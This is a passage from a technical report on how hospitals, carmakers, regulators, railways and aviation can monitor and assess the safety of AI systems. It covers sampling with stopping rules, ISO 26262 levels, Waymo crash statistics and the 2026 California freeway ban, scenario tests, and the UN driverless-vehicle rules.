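After the rollout, a hospital can check a random sample of its AI's work each month and decide in advance what result would make it pause the tool. Suppose it reviews 200 AI-drafted notes a month and expects about 11 to contain a serious error, based on the 5.3% rate in the Davis pilot. It could then set the limit at 20.

If the error rate is 5.3%, the hospital has about a 6% chance of pausing the tool unnecessarily during a year. If the rate doubles, the hospital has about a 65% chance of noticing in the first month and 88% within two months. Checking more often can make unnecessary pauses more likely. Reviewing 50 notes a week and pausing at seven serious errors would take about the same work, but the chance of an unnecessary pause within a year would rise to about 58%.

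Suppose the first month's sample contains exactly 20 serious errors. The hospital pauses the tool and updates its estimate. Since the Davis figure comes from elsewhere, it might count that evidence as only 100 notes, of which 5.3 had serious errors:

(5.3 + 20) ÷ (100 + 200) = 8.4%

The 95% range is about 6% to 12%. If the hospital had given all 356 Davis notes full weight, the estimate would have been 7.0%. With either weighting, the hospital knows more about its own tool than it could have learned from another hospital's study.

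Davis doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the review form, so 200 forms would take only about two hours, plus the time to read the notes. Hospitals can also watch for a rise in unedited notes, which could mean that doctors have stopped checking them. It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

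Monitoring alerts is harder than monitoring notes because an alert can change the outcome used to judge it. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires that the patient received antibiotics and had a body fluid tested. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which is somewhat reassuring.

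### Matching the method to the harm

Sampling with a stopping rule suits frequent errors that a reviewer can recognise, such as mistakes in notes. For alerts, a hospital should start with a silent trial to measure local performance, then use net benefit to choose a threshold.

Detecting harm to a small group of patients requires a separate sample of that group. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that two AI scribes copied 55% and 60% of interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated consultations. If 2% of a hospital's patients needed an interpreter and half of their notes contained a serious error, the overall error rate would rise only from 5.3% to 6.2%. A monthly sample of 200 notes would include about four from these patients, whereas a separate review of 50 interpreted consultations would expose the problem almost immediately.

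A single hospital can't review enough notes to monitor rare, severe harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one note in 100,000 causes a death, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 notes and find that none had caused one. A hospital that reviews 200 notes a month would need 125 years. A hundred hospitals with the same tool could do it in 15 months by pooling their reviews, but only if the supplier didn't substantially change the tool during that time. STPA is more practical because it can reveal dangers, like the out-of-date measurements in the earlier ward example, before anyone is harmed. The hospital can then add a fixed safeguard, such as requiring a doctor to confirm every drug order that the AI drafts.

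Hospitals that depend on one supplier need a stress test and staged updates, in which the supplier sends each new version to a few hospitals first. In the example of 100 hospitals with one triage model, monitoring would detect a bad update only after it had reached all of them. Monitoring could even add to the disruption, because hospitals with the same stopping rule might all switch the tool off in the same week. That would be safe only if their staff could still work without it.

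## Which methods suit AI in transport?

Car makers rate electronic faults with a risk matrix that has three ranks instead of two. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, they rank how badly a fault could hurt someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure), and how easily the driver could still avoid the harm (controllability). The three ranks determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the company must develop and test the part. This scheme suits driverless cars poorly, so their developers also rely on crash statistics and scenario tests.

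### How ISO 26262 sets a level

Severity and controllability run from 0 to 3, and exposure from 0 to 4. A controllability of 3 means the driver can do little or nothing. Engineers add the three ranks, as Schildbach explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). In exceptional cases, a company can rely on a part's record in earlier use instead of the full development process. The part's failure rate in that earlier use must be below the rate in the last column.

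| Sum of ranks | Level | Failures per billion hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | D (strictest) | 1 |
| 9 | C | 10 |
| 8 | B | 100 |
| 7 | A | 1,000 |
| 6 or less, or any rank of 0 | None | Ordinary quality management |

Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic, though he objects to any arithmetic on ordinal ranks. Adding logarithmic ranks distorts the result less than multiplying them, but a borderline rating can still change the result a great deal.

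Suppose a fault makes a car's automatic steering ignore temporary lane markings. The fault could kill a road worker (severity 3), and the driver would have no time to react (controllability 3). A typical private car encounters such markings six times a year, the borderline frequency mentioned earlier, which could count as exposure 2 or exposure 3 (once a month or more). Exposure 2 gives a sum of 8 and level B, while exposure 3 gives a sum of 9 and level C, for which the permitted failure rate is ten times lower.

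Now suppose a robotaxi has the same fault. It drives the same roads for 15 hours a day, compared with one hour for the private car, so it meets the markings about 90 times a year and clearly belongs in exposure 3. The standard's examples describe exposure by what an average driver, or the great majority of drivers, would meet. An assessor who copies an exposure rating from an ordinary car could therefore choose too low a level for a robotaxi.

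### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions, so it has no direct meaning in a car without a driver. Schildbach expects engineers to rate it 3, the least controllable class, for nearly every hazard. A fault with severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 1 would then rise from automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) B to ASIL D. Of the 12 combinations of nonzero severity and exposure, three receive an ASIL when controllability is 1, and nine do when it is 3.

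This is cautious, but it removes a useful distinction. A car that pulls onto the hard shoulder when a sensor fails gets the same controllability rank as one that stops in the fast lane. The standard also mostly assumes that switching off a faulty function leaves the car safe. But stopping can itself be dangerous, as when robotaxis blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additions. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. "Transferability" is how reliably the car can switch to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a seamless switch) to T3 (no workable fallback). A company must support its transferability rating with a lower confidence bound on the success rate under stated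 conditions.

For example, a driverless truck's design might include enough duplicate equipment for T0, but on a bridge without a hard shoulder the truck might only be able to stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. Shinde and colleagues treat a gap of two classes as an unsupported claim, so the company would have to change the design or keep the truck off such bridges. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the company would need about 300 consecutive successful trials on bridges to claim a 99% success rate there. The proposal doesn't set its own pass marks, and half its authors work for Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck developer.

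Even with both additions, the main limit of ISO 26262 is that it covers only malfunctions. A car whose sensors and chips all work as designed can still drive into a closed lane because its software is not good enough to recognise the closure.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Crash statistics avoid the question of what went wrong inside the car. In 2016, when Google's whole test fleet had 55 cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it must drive about

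3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. This is the easiest version of the test. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing the difference reliably would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before they put the cars into service. They were right about that, but Waymo has since reached almost the first distance by carrying passengers.

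Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The Waymo crashes come from reports required by US law, and include those that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers adjust the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raise the human injury count because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and that comparison favours Waymo even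 without such an adjustment.

Waymo employees did this analysis, so some caution is warranted. But the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over just 7.1 million miles. Flaws in the comparison alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large and persistent.

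The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold, and one death in any crash involving the fleet would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of road. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to detect a difference in deaths and doesn't report them separately. The drop in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but a type of accident that is rare and usually fatal could still be missing from the data.

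### Closed lanes on a Californian freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the closure incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused its freeway service in other states too. Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

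The DMV said similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Despite corrective measures since then, it banned Waymo from freeways in November, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

No one could have learned of this problem from the 82% figure. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, and entering a closure without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Even if the comparison had included freeways, the problem probably wouldn't have been visible in it. Suppose a fleet meets a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles, wrongly enters one in 20, and injures someone in one of every 100 entries. In a million miles it would meet ten closures, enter 0.5 of them and cause 0.005 injury crashes. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the average would rise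 by less than 1%. A regulator who counted closures would see that the cars wrongly entered 5% of them.

The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars handle construction zones worse than human drivers do. Human drivers enter them too, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The three cars on Route 101 shouldn't count as three independent failures, because they ran similar software and met the same closure.

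The average hides differences between ordinary crashes as well. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The table doesn't show which car hit which, so an engineer would need the individual reports to find out whether Waymo's braking contributes to these crashes.

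### Operating limits and scenario tests

The California ban keeps the cars off one type of road. Developers set such limits themselves in an "operational design domain", the roads, speeds and weather in which a system may drive. A limit avoids a risk that nobody can yet estimate, but it works only if the car can detect when it has reached the limit. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but a ban on construction zones is much harder to enforce because a zone may have appeared an hour ago.

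Within those limits, engineers can test a catalogue of scenarios, and ISO 34502 provides a framework for doing so. They might describe a road closure by the type of barrier, the lanes affected, the light, the traffic speed, the position of workers and the presence of police. Five options for each of these six features give 15,625 versions to simulate. Engineers can learn which of these versions the car fails, but not how it handles a type of barrier they never listed.

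A catalogue also doesn't give engineers a crash rate, because they would need to know how often each scenario occurs. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills its roads with realistic traffic and counts the crashes. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles. The paper puts that at about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so the test left out mistakes in perception, such as failing to recognise a row of cones. The accuracy of a simulated rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is, and the rate is more useful for finding faults than for claiming that a car is safe.

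Two standards organise this work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the closed lane. Engineers following it look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, improve the system or narrow its limits, and then search for conditions they haven't yet thought of. But it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, so a company still has to rate severity, exposure and controllability. UL 4600, an American standard, calls for a safety case covering the whole driverless vehicle. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a company can combine crash statistics, simulations and fallback trials in one argument. A reviewer could accept the statistics as evidence for city streets but not for freeways.

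### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have also chosen the safety case. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, record driving data and keep monitoring their cars in service (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on these measures and the safety case than on pass-or-fail tests.

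The rules don't specify a number of miles, but they require the car to drive at least as well as a competent human. That is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers would have avoided all of those, the benchmark would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it met the standard.

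UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the date as January 2027. The forum adopted two separate regulations, which may explain the difference. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China is writing mandatory standards that build on the UN rules, with more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves with or without a human ready to take over. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, called the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive proof that the technology is safe. The freeway incidents five months later support that view, since an audited process can still miss a particular arrangement of barriers.

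### Trains and aircraft

Railways and airlines also use risk matrices. The European railway standard EN 50126 includes one that combines frequency and severity, and leaves each railway to set the boundaries. The International Civil Aviation Organization's matrix rates likelihood with a number and severity with a letter, such as "3B", which prevents the common mistake of multiplying the two ratings.

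Exposure is easier to measure in rail and aviation than on roads. Railways record how many trains pass each signal, and airlines log every flight hour. But both sectors tolerate far fewer failures. Rules for large airliners allow a failure that would destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and EU railway rules set a similar target for technical failures that could directly kill many people. On roads, about one person dies for every 3.7 million hours of human driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

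Testing can't show that an AI system meets the aviation limit. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 820 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day. An aircraft maker would therefore have to design the aircraft so that an AI error alone can't destroy it. If the AI gave a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, a conventional system for blocking such commands could miss no more than one in 100,000 of them. An event tree suits this calculation, provided the two systems don't rely on the same sensor.

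A train can usually stop safely, unlike an aircraft in flight, and it meets far fewer kinds of situation than a car. Much railway AI only inspects equipment, so staff can check its work. Suppose a camera system misses 5% of cracked rails on each pass. If its misses were independent, two passes would miss only 0.25%. But the same model looking at the same crack will probably miss it again, so a second pass may add little. The railway can find out how much it adds by testing a sample of the same track with ultrasonic equipment.

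### Choosing by type of failure

ISO 26262 remains a good method for faults in sensors, brakes and computers, as long as engineers base exposure ratings on how the vehicle will be used. For a driverless vehicle, they also need to know how often its fallback succeeds on each type of road.

Crash statistics work best for injuries that happen often enough to count, and they can also reveal a bad software update. At Waymo's average rate, a new version should have about 13 injury crashes in its first 20 million miles. If the company paused any version that reached 22 within that distance, it would pause about 2% of versions that matched the average rate and about 85% of those with double the rate. This requires records of miles and crashes for each version, because a total covering several years would hide the change.

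Rare situations such as freeway closures need scenario tests, and a car's operation should be limited until the results are good enough. The evidence should be measured by the number of closures rather than miles driven. To show that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company would need it to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake. If a car met one closure per 100,000 miles, that would take 300 million miles of freeway driving, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulated and staged closures. STPA can help engineers decide what to stage, such as a closure where a police car's signals conflict with the map.

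Assessing a failure that could stop many vehicles at once requires a stress test of the whole fleet. The city and the company need three figures that don't depend on how many safe miles the cars have driven: how many cars could stop at the same time, how many cars remote staff can help in an hour, and how long it takes to clear a road for an ambulance.
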